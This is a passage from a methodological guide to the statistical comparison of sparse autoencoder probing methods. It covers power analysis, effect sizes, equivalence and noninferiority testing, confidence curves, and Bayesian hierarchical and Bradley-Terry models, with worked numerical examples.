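Adding tasks doesn't show whether the same method would win after retraining. Chanin compared four SAE variants, each trained with three seeds, on the 113-task suite. When the probes could use five features, the same variant scored best with every seed. When they could use 16, a different variant scored best with each seed, and differences between seeds accounted for more of the variation in scores (21%) than differences between variants (17%).

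Pairing runs in every possible way doesn't create more replications. Three SAEs of design A and three of design B form nine A–B pairs, but each SAE appears in three of them, so one unlucky run affects a third of the differences. If each SAE's mean score has variance σ² across training runs, the difference between the design averages has variance 2σ²/3, not the 2σ²/9 that nine independent pairs would give. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, which measures how similar SAEs from different seeds are, treats its comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent for this reason.

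### Language models as replications

A claim about SAEs in general also has to hold in more than one underlying model. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng studied this for image models by training 60 SAEs on the same images, using activations from five pretrained networks, called backbones. The backbones were the same size but had been trained in four different ways. Gohil and colleagues scored each SAE on seven metrics and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the backbone and how much from the SAE's settings.

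Across the 60 SAEs, which were trained on five backbones, the choice of backbone explained over 90% of the variance on three of the seven metrics and over 60% on five. The SAE's settings were the largest factor only for reconstruction error. The SAEs trained on one backbone, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, showed no spatial structure beyond chance, while those trained on the other four all showed strong structure. For a claim about image models in general, the 60 SAEs are therefore closer to five observations than to 60.

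These percentages describe raw scores, so they may exaggerate the problem for a paired comparison. If a backbone raises the scores of methods A and B equally, subtracting one score from the other removes its effect, just as it removes the effect of task difficulty. The backbone matters to the comparison only if A's lead over B changes from one backbone to another. Gohil and colleagues show that the backbone can greatly affect raw scores, but researchers need to run both methods on several models to measure changes in the lead directly.

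Choices in the evaluation can also affect every row of a table. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* studies scores for how well a language model can explain SAE features. On all four metrics and both models tested, choices in the scoring procedure together caused more variation than the choice of SAE architecture. Scoring more features with the same procedure would not reveal this variation.

### How many tasks are enough

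Researchers can estimate how many tasks they need before running the comparison. Power is the chance that a test finds a significant difference when the true difference has a given size. For a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for matched pairs that applies equally to paired differences:

n = σ²(t_0.975 + t_0.80)² / d²

Here d is the true mean difference, σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, and the t values are percentiles of the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With many tasks the t values are close to 1.96 and 0.84, so the smallest difference the study can reliably detect is about 2.8σ/√n.

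The constructed table has a standard deviation of 0.0114. This is also realistic, because the width of Deshpande's interval implies about the same standard deviation across the 60 families. It gives these detectable differences:

| Independent tasks | Normal approximation | With t values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0143 | 0.0190 |
| 12 | 0.0092 | 0.0101 |
| 29 | 0.0059 | 0.0061 |
| 57 | 0.0042 | 0.0043 |
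| 78 | 0.0036 | 0.0037 |
| 113 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |

Under the normal approximation, a study with five tasks could detect a difference as small as 0.014, but the true minimum is about 0.019. Rutterford and colleagues warn that the approximation is too optimistic for small samples, and advise avoiding trials with few clusters altogether.

The number of independent tasks is usually smaller than the number of rows. If the 113 tasks count as only 78 independent ones, the detectable difference rises from 0.0030 to about 0.0036. If they count as 29, it rises to about 0.006. Detecting a true difference of 0.001 would require about 1,020 independent tasks, because a difference one-third as large takes nine times as many tasks to detect.

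A study with five tasks would usually miss an advantage of 0.010, which many researchers would consider worth reporting. The power calculation should use a difference that would matter in practice, chosen in advance, because power calculated from the observed difference only restates the p-value.

### Tasks, examples, seeds or models

The best use of extra computing time depends on the largest source of uncertainty. A pilot study can estimate each source separately:

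| What the pilot shows | What to add |
|---|---|
| A's lead varies widely from one family to another | Tasks from new families |
| A's lead varies widely between tasks in the same family | More tasks in existing families can also help |
| Test-sampling noise is as large as the spread between tasks | Test examples |
| Refitting a probe on the same activations changes its score | Probe seeds |
| Retraining the SAE changes which method wins | SAE training runs |
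| The claim covers models beyond those in the pilot | Language models, preferably of different kinds |

Suppose that within-task noise has a standard deviation of 0.006 and is part of the total standard deviation of 0.0114. If all of this noise came from test sampling, using four times as many test examples would halve it and lower the total to 0.0101. This would improve precision as much as adding 26% more independent tasks. Even removing the noise entirely would only match adding 38% more tasks. If labels are cheap and new datasets are hard to find, adding examples may still be the better choice.

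Training runs can matter much more. Suppose, as an invented example, that the mean difference between two designs varies from one pair of trained SAEs to the next with a standard deviation of 0.003. If P is the number of pairs and the designs' relative strengths on different tasks stay the same after retraining, then

variance of the mean difference = 0.003²/P + 0.0114²/(effective number of tasks)

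With one pair and 78 effective tasks, the standard error is 0.0033. Ten times as many tasks would lower it only to 0.0030, while training two more pairs would lower it to 0.0022.

Researchers often add tasks anyway because training more SAEs takes much longer than evaluating them on more tasks. In Chanin's study, training one of the 12 SAEs took about three hours on a high-end GPU. Running the 113-task suite on an SAE took only 5 to 15 minutes once the language model's activations had been stored. Two more pairs of SAEs would need about 12 hours of training, plus at most an hour of evaluation.

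## Effect sizes and practical equivalence

With enough tasks, a t-test, like the sign test, can give a significant result for a difference too small for any user to notice. With the constructed table's standard deviation of 0.0114, a mean difference is significant if it exceeds about 0.0072 on 12 independent tasks, 0.0021 on 113 or 0.0007 on 1,000.

In one example from Benavoli and colleagues, a Wilcoxon test of two versions of a decision-tree program on 54 datasets gave a p-value below 0.001, although their accuracies hardly differed. In another, two other classifiers differed by only about 0.2 percentage points on one hepatitis dataset. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 cross-validation results and 0.048 with all 100.

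The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as evidence that two methods are equal. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which based the claim on a non-significant test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. To distinguish these cases, researchers need an interval estimate of the difference and must decide how large a difference would matter.

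### Five effect sizes

In the table below, e is 1 − AUC, the share of pairs that a probe puts in the wrong order. d̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the paired differences, and R₊ and R₋ are the Wilcoxon rank sums for A's wins and losses.

| Effect size | Formula | Constructed table |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference | d̄ | −0.0006 |
| Relative reduction in error | (e_B − e_A)/e_B | Requires the scores themselves |
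| Standardised paired difference | d_z = d̄/s | −0.05 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | (R₊ − R₋)/(R₊ + R₋) | +0.15 |
| Probability of superiority | (wins + ties/2)/n | 0.75 |

The raw mean difference is the best default effect size because it is in units of AUC, so readers can compare it with the differences they care about.

The relative reduction in error is more informative when scores are close to 1. In the pooling comparison described earlier, switching from raw activations to SAE features lowered the mean last-token AUC from 0.934 to 0.919. The loss is only 0.015, but the share of misordered pairs rises from 6.6% to 8.1%, a 23% increase. These percentages should not be averaged over tasks. Suppose A halves B's error on one task, from 0.02 to 0.01, and doubles it on another, from 0.01 to 0.02. The relative reductions are +50% and −100%, which average −25%, even though the two changes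 cancel out. Averaging the logarithm of e_A/e_B instead gives zero.

The standardised paired difference, d_z, measures how consistent an advantage is, not how much it matters. If A led by 0.001 on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.0005, d_z would be 2. This is huge by the usual benchmarks of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one, but users would gain only 0.001. Those benchmarks also come from comparisons of separate groups, and Lakens notes that none exist for d_z. If the two methods' scores have equal spread, the paired and unpaired versions agree only when the scores correlate at 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the paired value is 2.2 times the unpaired one.

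The probability of superiority is the win rate with ties counted as half. An unpaired version compares A's score on one random task with B's score on another. That version could be close to 0.5 even if A won every task by 0.005, because tasks vary much more in difficulty. Papers should state which version they report.

In the constructed table, the standardised difference slightly favours B, while the rank-biserial correlation slightly favours A. A's wins total 45 thousandths and its losses 52, so A trails by 7. When the differences are replaced by their Wilcoxon ranks, the wins still total 45 but the losses total only 33, so A leads by 12. The losses shrink mainly because the grammar loss of 30 thousandths gets a rank of only 12. Both effects are too small for their signs to mean much.

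### Where an equivalence margin comes from

The equivalence margin, δ, is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Statistical methods cannot determine this number, and the paper on *baymedr*, a software package for clinical trials, leaves the choice to experts in the field or to regulators. For a comparison of probes, the margin can be based on the consequences of errors in use, the resources the method requires or the noise in the measurements.

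*Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin based on use in medicine, which is 9 mm on a 100 mm scale for back pain because at that point patients report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal". Similarly, if a probe screens 10,000 harmless messages a day and reviewers have time for 50 more false alarms, the margin is 0.5 percentage points in the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold. The margin should be stated as a false-alarm rate, not as AUC, because two probes with the same AUC can produce different numbers of false alarms at the same threshold.

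Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, compared two ways of training image classifiers that can also detect unfamiliar images. They used a margin of 0.01 AUC because one method was harder to implement and tune, and they judged that a smaller gain would not justify the extra work. They acknowledge that an earlier study chose this margin only when analysing its data, so they treat the test as an illustration.

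The same reasoning applies to SAE probes, which need an SAE as well as a language model. A team that must train its own SAE might want a gain of at least 0.01, while a team with a suitable released SAE might accept 0.002. The margin can also differ for gains and losses, for example if a small loss matters little but switching methods takes a lot of work.

When neither theory nor costs suggest a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This is convenient, but it gives smaller studies wider margins. The earlier power calculation would give a margin of about 0.010 for 12 independent tasks and 0.003 for 113. The difference that matters to users doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so this method should be a last resort.

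### A threshold from measurement noise

Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, derived a threshold of practical irrelevance from the data:

1. Split each dataset into two halves with the same proportion of each class.
2. Tune and train a classifier on one half, and measure its error rate on the other. Then swap the halves and repeat.
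3. Take the absolute difference between the two error rates.
4. Find the median of these differences over all datasets, using only the three best classifiers on each.

The first estimate was 0.0112. The second was the median difference between the error rate predicted by cross-validation on one half and the actual error rate on the other half, which was 0.0134. Wainer used the lower estimate. As a check, he looked at an online contest to tell cats from dogs, in which entrants received scores on two test sets. The median difference between the two scores was 0.0068 for the top 50 entries.

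The three best classifiers were random forests, gradient boosting and one type of support vector machine. The Nemenyi test found no significant differences among them, but Wainer rightly did not treat this as evidence of equivalence. A Bayesian analysis gave each pair a probability between 0.64 and 0.83 of differing by less than 0.0112. Halving that threshold lowered the probabilities to between 0.33 and 0.51, so the conclusion depends heavily on the threshold.

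Wainer argues that there is little point in improving a classifier by less than its error rate is likely to change on new data. This is sensible advice for tuning one classifier on one dataset, but less convincing as a margin for the mean difference over 115 datasets. Much of the noise averages out over that many datasets, and an average gain of 0.005 could be both measurable and useful. A new sample also tends to move both classifiers' scores in the same direction, so the change in one score overstates the noise in their difference. Finally, smaller datasets would produce a larger margin, which would make it easier to call methods equivalent when the data are poor.

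### The 0.01 convention

Many comparisons of classifiers use a margin of 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy. Benavoli and colleagues adopted it in their tutorial, calling two classifiers practically equivalent if their mean accuracies differ by less than 1%. They justify this margin in a footnote, where they write that 1% "seems to be a reasonable choice" for classification and that other fields may need another value. Wainer's 0.0112 is close, but it measures noise and does not show that users are indifferent to differences of that size.

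A difference of 0.01 in accuracy means one more correct answer per 100 examples. In AUC, it means one more correctly ordered pair per 100 pairs, and, as with the earlier gains of 0.005, its importance depends on the starting point:

| AUC of method B | Misordered pairs | After a gain of 0.01 | After a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 39% | 41% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0% | 2% |

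An equivalence margin of 0.01 may be reasonable for AUCs around 0.60, but near 1 it would mean that a probe with an AUC of 0.991 counts as equivalent to a perfect one.

A margin on the ratio of errors avoids this problem. Drug regulators use this kind of margin. According to Tomek and colleagues, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of the average drug levels they produce in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The limits are reciprocals, so the result does not depend on which drug is in the numerator. With the same limits for e_A/e_B, a probe with an error of 0.40 could count as equivalent to one whose error is up to 0.10 higher, but for a probe with an error of 0.01, the other error could be only 0.0025 higher. This range is probably too wide for many comparisons of probes, and error ratios become unstable when scores are nearly perfect, but the approach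 suits uses in which every remaining error matters.

### Two one-sided tests

The null hypothesis of the standard equivalence test is that the methods differ by at least δ, so the researcher needs evidence to conclude that they are equivalent, rather than that they differ as in the usual test. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits the procedure to Schuirmann and Westlake, who worked on drug comparisons.

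1. Fix δ before seeing the results.
2. Test whether the true mean is above −δ, using t_L = (d̄ + δ)/SE.
3. Test whether the true mean is below +δ, using t_U = (d̄ − δ)/SE.
4. Declare the methods equivalent if both one-sided p-values are below 0.05, and report the larger one.

The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because both must reject their null hypotheses to establish equivalence. If the true difference is δ or more in either direction, at least one of the null hypotheses is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

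The procedure gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail.

For the constructed table with δ = 0.01, the result depends on what counts as an observation:

| Unit | Mean | 90% interval | Larger p-value | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks | −0.0006 | −0.0065 to +0.0053 | 0.008 | Yes |
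| 6 task families | −0.0033 | −0.0155 to +0.0090 | 0.16 | No |

The first result is too optimistic because the tasks are related, and the second is for the mean over families rather than the mean over tasks. For the mean over tasks, the cluster-robust standard error of 0.0042 gives a 90% interval of −0.0090 to +0.0079, and the methods just pass the equivalence test. The standard error of 0.0053 from the design effect gives −0.011 to +0.010, and they fail. Six families are too few to settle whether the methods are equivalent.

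Equivalence tests often need a lot of data. For n independent tasks and two methods that are truly equal on average, the approximate number needed for 80% power is

n = s²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ²

With s = 0.0114, a margin of 0.01 requires about 11 tasks by this formula, a margin of 0.005 requires 45, and a margin of 0.001 requires more than 1,100. The actual number needed is slightly higher when the study is small or the true difference between the methods is not zero.

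The same problem arises with training runs. In the study that Knopov and Shvai revisited, two runs of each training method gave average AUCs within 0.006 of each other, but the equivalence test gave p = 0.33. In a simulation, the test passed only about 3% of the time with two runs. Even if the methods were exactly equal, 80% power would require about 12 runs of each. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 3,542, because it is based on so few runs.

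### What equivalence on average can hide

Even if the constructed methods pass on average, A still loses by 0.030 on grammar, three times the margin, so the methods are not interchangeable for someone who needs a grammar probe. A also loses by more than the margin on Entailment 1 (0.012) and by exactly the margin on Entailment 2. All nine of A's wins are inside the margin, so none is large enough to matter by this standard.

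Easy tasks can also make methods look equivalent. Suppose someone adds 12 tasks on which both constructed methods score 1.000. The added differences are all zero, which halves the mean difference and reduces the standard error. The 90% interval narrows to −0.0030 to +0.0025, so the methods now pass the equivalence test even with a margin of 0.005, which they would have failed on the original 12 tasks. Researchers should also report the test without tasks on which both methods are nearly perfect, and list every task with a difference larger than the margin.

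### Noninferiority: a test in one direction

Sometimes a new method only has to avoid being much worse than the existing one, for instance because it takes less compute or is easier to inspect. A noninferiority test uses only one of the two one-sided tests. For the constructed table, it checks whether the lower end of the 90% interval is above −0.01. A passes with tasks as units (lower end −0.0065) but fails with families as units (−0.0155).

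Deshpande used this kind of test for the SAE training penalty described earlier, which is meant to preserve what linear probes can read. The penalty might have distorted the activations in ways that harm the language model, so Deshpande replaced GPT-2's activations at one layer with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and new next-token predictions. This divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. The test used the ratio of the divergence for the SAE trained with the penalty to the divergence for a standard SAE, so values below 1 favour the penalty.

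Deshpande fixed the measure, the sample size and a margin of 1.01 before opening the test data, which were 2,048 new text sequences of 256 tokens each. The test required the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 1.01 in each of three pairs of SAEs, so the new SAE could be at most 1% worse. A 95% interval is stricter than the usual 90% because it leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5%.

| Pair | Ratio | 95% interval |
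|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9905 | 0.9880 to 0.9929 |
| 2 | 0.9744 | 0.9720 to 0.9768 |
| 3 | 0.9777 | 0.9755 to 0.9800 |

All three pairs pass. The intervals are also below 1, which suggests the new SAEs disturb the model slightly less, but Deshpande treats this as secondary because the study was designed to test noninferiority.

These intervals account only for variation from the choice of text. If we treat the three pairs as the observations, the mean ratio is 0.981, with a 95% interval of 0.960 to 1.002. The whole interval is still below 1.01, so there is reasonable evidence that the training method is noninferior for this layer of GPT-2. But the interval now includes 1, so it no longer shows an improvement.

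The new SAEs still did worse than the standard ones on the name-completion test described earlier, where the original model was correct on 99.66% of prompts. They lowered accuracy and, in all three pairs, moved the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one further from its original value. This loss wasn't visible in the average over ordinary text, just as the loss on grammar isn't visible in the mean in the constructed table.

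### Four verdicts

An ordinary test and an equivalence test together lead to four possible verdicts on method A:

| Verdict | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Entirely above zero | Extends beyond the margin |
| Worse | Entirely below zero | Extends beyond the margin |
| Equivalent | May or may not include zero | Entirely inside the margin |
| Undecided | Includes zero | Extends beyond the margin |

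"Better" here establishes only the direction. To claim an advantage large enough to matter, the whole interval must lie above +δ.

A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. In Deshpande's comparison on concept probes, the 95% interval for the difference, −0.0069 to −0.0012, excludes zero but lies inside a margin of 0.01. The new SAE is therefore equivalent under that margin, with a small detectable loss. Under a margin of 0.005 it would be judged worse, so the margin must be fixed in advance.

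The result for the constructed table is undecided when families are the units. More families could change that result, but reporting "no significant difference" would suggest that the question was already settled.

### Confidence curves

Any verdict depends on the chosen margin and confidence level. A confidence curve, introduced by Allan Birnbaum in 1961, shows the result and requires neither. The horizontal axis shows every possible true difference, and the height of the curve is the two-sided p-value from testing that difference. The curve peaks at the observed mean difference. A horizontal line at 0.05 meets the curve at the ends of the 95% interval, and a line at 0.10 does the same for the 90% interval.

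The constructed table gives these points on two curves:

| Hypothetical mean difference | p-value, 12 tasks | p-value, 6 families |
|---|---|---|
| −0.010 | 0.015 | 0.32 |
| −0.005 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| +0.005 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| +0.010 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

The case for replacing significance tests with these curves is that a single p-value mixes the size of a difference with the precision of its measurement. On a curve, the position of the peak shows the size and the width shows the precision. The curve also gives a p-value for every possible difference, not only for zero. With families as units, zero and a loss of 0.0065 both have a p-value of 0.62 because they are equally far from the observed mean, so the data give no more reason to believe in equality than in a loss of that size.

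Curves can also reconcile studies that seem to disagree. Suppose two large studies both find an advantage of 0.006, with standard errors of 0.0025 and 0.004. Only the first is significant, but their curves peak in the same place and overlap heavily, so the second study supports the first.

The main objection to a curve is that it provides no decision rule, so two readers can draw different conclusions from it. That is acceptable in exploratory work, where Tomek and colleagues also consider strict cut-offs unnecessary. A team that must decide whether to replace its probes still benefits from fixing a margin and an error rate in advance. A curve also depends on the same assumptions as the test behind it. If tasks are the units of analysis, a loss of 0.010 looks implausible, but if families are the units, the same 12 differences are quite compatible with that loss.

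## Bayesian hierarchical comparison

A hierarchical model estimates the true difference between two methods on every task, together with the distribution those differences come from. That distribution can be used to estimate how likely one method is to beat the other on the next task. A confidence interval for the mean difference doesn't give this probability. Separate tests on each task don't either, and they don't use the other tasks' results to estimate how much the two methods usually differ. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) develops a hierarchical model for pairs of classifiers cross-validated on many datasets.

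### The model, layer by layer

Suppose researchers run k-fold cross-validation m times on each task, using the same folds for both methods. This gives n = mk paired differences for task i, which form a list x_i. The model has one layer for folds and one for tasks:

x_i ~ MVN(δ_i, Σ_i)

δ_i ~ t(δ_0, σ_0, ν)

The first line models the noise within a task as multivariate normal. Every fold difference has mean δ_i and variance σ_i², and any two have correlation ρ = 1/k, the conventional value for overlapping folds. Σ_i contains these variances and the corresponding covariances. With ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, the 100 results carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

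The second line describes how the true differences vary between tasks. They follow a Student distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but makes extreme values more likely.

| Parameter | Meaning | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| σ_i | Standard deviation of the fold differences on task i | Uniform from 0 to 1,000 times the average observed value |
| δ_0 | Centre of the true differences across tasks | Uniform from −1 to 1 |
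| σ_0 | Scale of the true differences, close to the between-task spread when ν is large | Uniform from 0 to 1,000 times the standard deviation of the task means |
| ν | Heaviness of the tails: small values allow a few extreme tasks, and above 30 the distribution is almost normal | Gamma(α, β), with α uniform from 0.5 to 5 and β uniform from 0.05 to 0.15 |

Fitting the model involves drawing thousands of samples from the posterior distribution of all these parameters. This took about three minutes on a laptop for 50 datasets with 100 fold results each. The hierarchical model gives noisy datasets less weight, while the Wilcoxon test uses only the average difference on each dataset and does not account for noise.

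Researchers often score probes on a separate test set instead of using cross-validation. The first layer can then be d_i ~ N(δ_i, s_i²), where d_i is the observed difference and s_i is its standard error from DeLong's test.

### Shrinkage by hand

A simpler model with normal distributions in both layers shows how the tasks inform each other. Let σ be the within-task noise, τ the between-task spread and μ the mean true difference. The best estimate of the true difference on task i is

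w × d_i + (1 − w) × μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Each estimate moves from the observed difference towards the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. The noisier the task, the further it moves.

For the constructed table, suppose that the noise and the spread are both 0.010 and that the mean is −0.0006. The grammar estimate is then:

1. w = 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0001) = 0.5.
2. The estimate is 0.5 × (−0.030) + 0.5 × (−0.0006) = −0.0153.
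3. Its posterior standard deviation is σ√w = 0.0071, so the 95% interval is −0.029 to −0.001.

A's observed loss of 0.030 on grammar shrinks to about 0.015, and its lead of 0.009 on code shrinks to about 0.004. The round values for noise and spread used here are only illustrative. With the noise of 0.006 from earlier sections, the table implies a spread of about 0.0097, and the grammar loss shrinks only to 0.022.

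Shrinkage makes sense because the most extreme of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. It reduces the expected squared error, averaged over tasks, from σ² to wσ², or by half in this example. Corani and colleagues proved that the same reduction holds for correlated folds. They also simulated true differences that clustered around two values, 0.005 and 0.020, a pattern the Student distribution cannot represent. Shrinkage still cut the mean squared error from 0.00036 for the raw averages to 0.00017 with 5 datasets, 0.00014 with 10 and 0.00012 with 50.

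This improvement is an average over tasks, and shrinkage can make the estimate worse for a task that is truly unusual. If A's true loss on grammar is 0.030, the shrunken estimate has 2.4 times the expected squared error of the raw one. The Student distribution limits this error because its heavy tails give extreme tasks more probability. With ν = 1 and the same quartiles as the normal distribution, the grammar estimate would be about −0.021 instead of −0.015.

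### The mean difference and the next task

The model estimates the mean difference over the population of tasks and predicts the difference on one new task. These two quantities are easy to confuse.

In the normal model with a flat prior on the mean, the posterior for the mean difference is centred at −0.0006 and has a standard deviation of √((0.010² + 0.010²)/12), or 0.0041. The mean difference therefore has a 98% probability of lying within a region of practical equivalence (ROPE) of ±0.01.

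The true difference on the next task varies much more. If we hold the mean and the spread fixed, its standard deviation is 0.010, and it falls inside the ROPE with probability of about 0.68. B is better by more than 0.01 with probability 0.17, and A with probability 0.14. Allowing for uncertainty about the mean lowers the probability of falling inside the ROPE to 0.64. More tasks would make the mean more certain, but the spread between tasks would still limit how well we can predict the next one.

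The width of the ROPE also matters, and critics object that any choice is arbitrary. Corani and colleagues use the usual ±0.01 for accuracy but suggest showing the results for several widths. This is a good reply, because readers can then use the margin that suits them:

| ROPE (constructed data) | Mean difference inside | Next task inside |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.005 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ±0.010 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
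| ±0.020 | Above 0.99 | 0.95 |

Corani and colleagues report a probability that differs from both columns. For each posterior sample of δ_0, σ_0 and ν, they calculate how likely the next task is to favour A, favour B or fall inside the ROPE, and record the most likely of the three. Their "P(rope)" is the share of samples in which the ROPE is the most likely outcome. In their illustration, the probability that the next task falls inside the ROPE is 0.90, 0.67 and 0 in three samples. The ROPE is the most likely outcome in two of the three, so P(rope) is 67%, but the average of the three probabilities is 52%.

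The gap can be large. In the constructed example, with the spread fixed at 0.010 and the mean uncertain, the ROPE is the most likely outcome in about 98% of samples. This exceeds the rule's 95% threshold, so the methods count as practically equivalent. Yet there is a 36% chance that they differ by more than 0.01 on the next task. Papers that use this rule should also report the average probability for the next task.

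### Simulated comparisons

Corani and colleagues tested the model on simulated classifiers, with 500 repetitions for each number of datasets. These are the results with 50 datasets:

| Centre of the true differences | Wilcoxon test rejects equality | Model declares equivalence | Model declares a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 5% | About 70% | Never |
| 0.005 | About 25% | About 40% | Never |

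There were no false claims in 500 repetitions, so the true rate is probably below 0.6%. That is low, but both simulated centres are well inside the region of practical equivalence (ROPE). False claims would be more likely with a centre just below 0.010, which the simulations did not include. The Wilcoxon test is a test of exact equality, so rejecting is correct when the centre is 0.005, even if the difference is too small to matter.

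Two one-sided tests can establish that classifiers are equivalent without a Bayesian model, although the paper describes this as impossible for null hypothesis tests. The paper's claim is true of a single test against zero.

Making fewer claims lowers power. When the centre was 0.015, just outside the ROPE, the Wilcoxon test detected the difference more often than the hierarchical test. The two tests had similar power once the centre was above 0.020.

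A harder simulation compared linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear classifier, with a decision tree in 54 artificial settings. The linear classifier was better by 0.02 on average and by more than 0.01 in 65% of settings. Each of 200 repetitions used a sample of 36 settings. The Wilcoxon test detected the difference in 28% of repetitions and the hierarchical model in 27.5%. In another 44%, the model favoured the linear classifier over each alternative by odds of at least 3 to 1, without reaching 95% probability. In 2% of repetitions, it wrongly favoured equivalence by similar odds.

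On real data, the hierarchical model and the Wilcoxon test can lead to opposite conclusions. The Wilcoxon test found a significant difference between the two nearly identical versions of a decision-tree program, but the hierarchical model gave a probability of 1.00 that the difference lay within the ROPE. Halving the ROPE's width did not change this result.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

Benavoli and colleagues also describe a faster test that needs only one difference per task. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of differences, and works as follows:

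1. Add an artificial difference of zero to the observed differences.
2. Give every difference a random weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution in which each real task counts as one observation and the artificial one as half.
3. Average the differences of every pair of tasks, including each task with itself. Sort these averages into three groups (B better, inside the ROPE, A better) and add up the products of the two tasks' weights in each group.
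4. Record which group has the largest total, and repeat with new weights. Benavoli and colleagues drew 150,000 sets of weights in less than a second.

A simpler version, the Bayesian sign test, uses single tasks instead of pairs. In the constructed table, ten differences are inside a ROPE of ±0.01 and two favour B by more than that. The ROPE has the largest weight in 99.6% of posterior draws. Without a ROPE, the probability that A wins more often than B is 97%. Both figures overstate the certainty because the test ignores within-task noise and treats the 12 tasks as independent.

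Unlike the ordinary Wilcoxon test, the Bayesian version does not require symmetric differences, but it is no better suited to claims about the mean. In the earlier example with 96 small gains and 16 large losses, it would still strongly favour A without a ROPE.

Benavoli and colleagues ran this test and the hierarchical model on ten pairs of classifiers. The results largely agreed, but not for AODE, a relative of naive Bayes, and a decision tree:

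| Method | AODE better | ROPE | Decision tree better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian signed-rank test | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

They attribute such disagreements to noise in the cross-validation results. Only the hierarchical model accounts for this noise, so they prefer it, but they recommend the signed-rank version for jobs that need hundreds of quick tests.

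### Many methods at once

Both approaches compare two methods at a time. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, gives each method a single strength, β, and estimates all the strengths together from a table of wins:

P(A beats B) = e^β_A / (e^β_A + e^β_B)

The number of A's wins over B follows a binomial distribution with this probability. The strengths come from a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown standard deviation, so they also shrink towards each other. A tie counts as half a win for each method, and each method's total is rounded up. The choice among seven priors for the standard deviation made no important difference.

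Wainer calls two methods practically equivalent if the chance that one beats the other is between 0.45 and 0.55. This definition works with any metric, including errors in dollars, because it depends only on which method wins. He admits that the limits are his own, somewhat arbitrary judgement. In an example with five classifiers on 20 datasets, the leader, XGBoost, had an estimated 0.51 probability of beating LightGBM, a similar program. The posterior probability that the true value lay between 0.45 and 0.55 was only 0.49, so the data did not establish equivalence.

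The choice of method can still matter when the win probability is near 0.5. If A wins half the tasks by 0.10 and loses the other half by 0.10, the methods are equivalent under this definition, but choosing the wrong one for a task loses 0.10. The definition also treats the methods as different if A wins every task by only 0.0001. To avoid counting such small wins, Wainer proposes calling a result a tie when the difference is small compared with its variation across folds. This removes wins that may be noise, but a trivial difference still counts as a win if it is measured precisely enough.

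The model also overstates how much the data show, because it treats the results of different pairs as independent. Five methods produce 200 pairwise results on 20 datasets, but those results come from only 20 datasets. If k methods are equally good and every order is equally likely, the difference between two methods' total wins on one dataset has a variance of k(k + 1)/6, but the model assumes k/2. The true variance is therefore (k + 1)/3 times the assumed one, or about 5.7 times for 16 methods.

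This probably explains why Wainer got a more certain order for three classifiers when he included 13 others than when he analysed the three alone, which surprised him. It may also explain how he found at least eight equivalent pairs among 16 classifiers on 132 datasets. He required a 95% probability that two methods were equivalent by his definition, but under a flat prior, 132 direct comparisons between two evenly matched methods could give at most about 75%.

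He also checked the predictions on new datasets. In comparisons of five classifiers, 90% intervals for the win probability contained only 39% to 44% of the win rates observed on ten new datasets, and he concludes that the model is overconfident. This is weak evidence, because a win rate over ten datasets is so noisy that even a well-calibrated model would reach only about 45%. The repeated use of the same datasets is a stronger reason to distrust the intervals.

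### Layers for task families and language models

A single layer for tasks treats three news tasks as three separate draws from the population. With several task families and several language models, the true difference on task i in model m can instead be

δ_im = μ + F_f(i) + T_i + M_m + R_im

Here F is the effect of the task's family, T is the effect of the task itself, M is the effect of the language model, and R is anything specific to that task in that model. Each has a normal distribution with mean zero and its own spread. Each task belongs to one family but appears with every language model, so a model's effect applies to tasks in every family.

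For a single language model, suppose the spread between families is 0.010, the spread within a family is 0.002, and the noise is still 0.010. In the constructed table, the two entailment tasks have a mean difference of −0.011. With one layer, their estimates shrink to −0.006 on average. With a family layer, the family effect puts them at −0.007, because each task's data also informs the other's estimate. The grammar task, which is alone in its family, still shrinks to −0.015.

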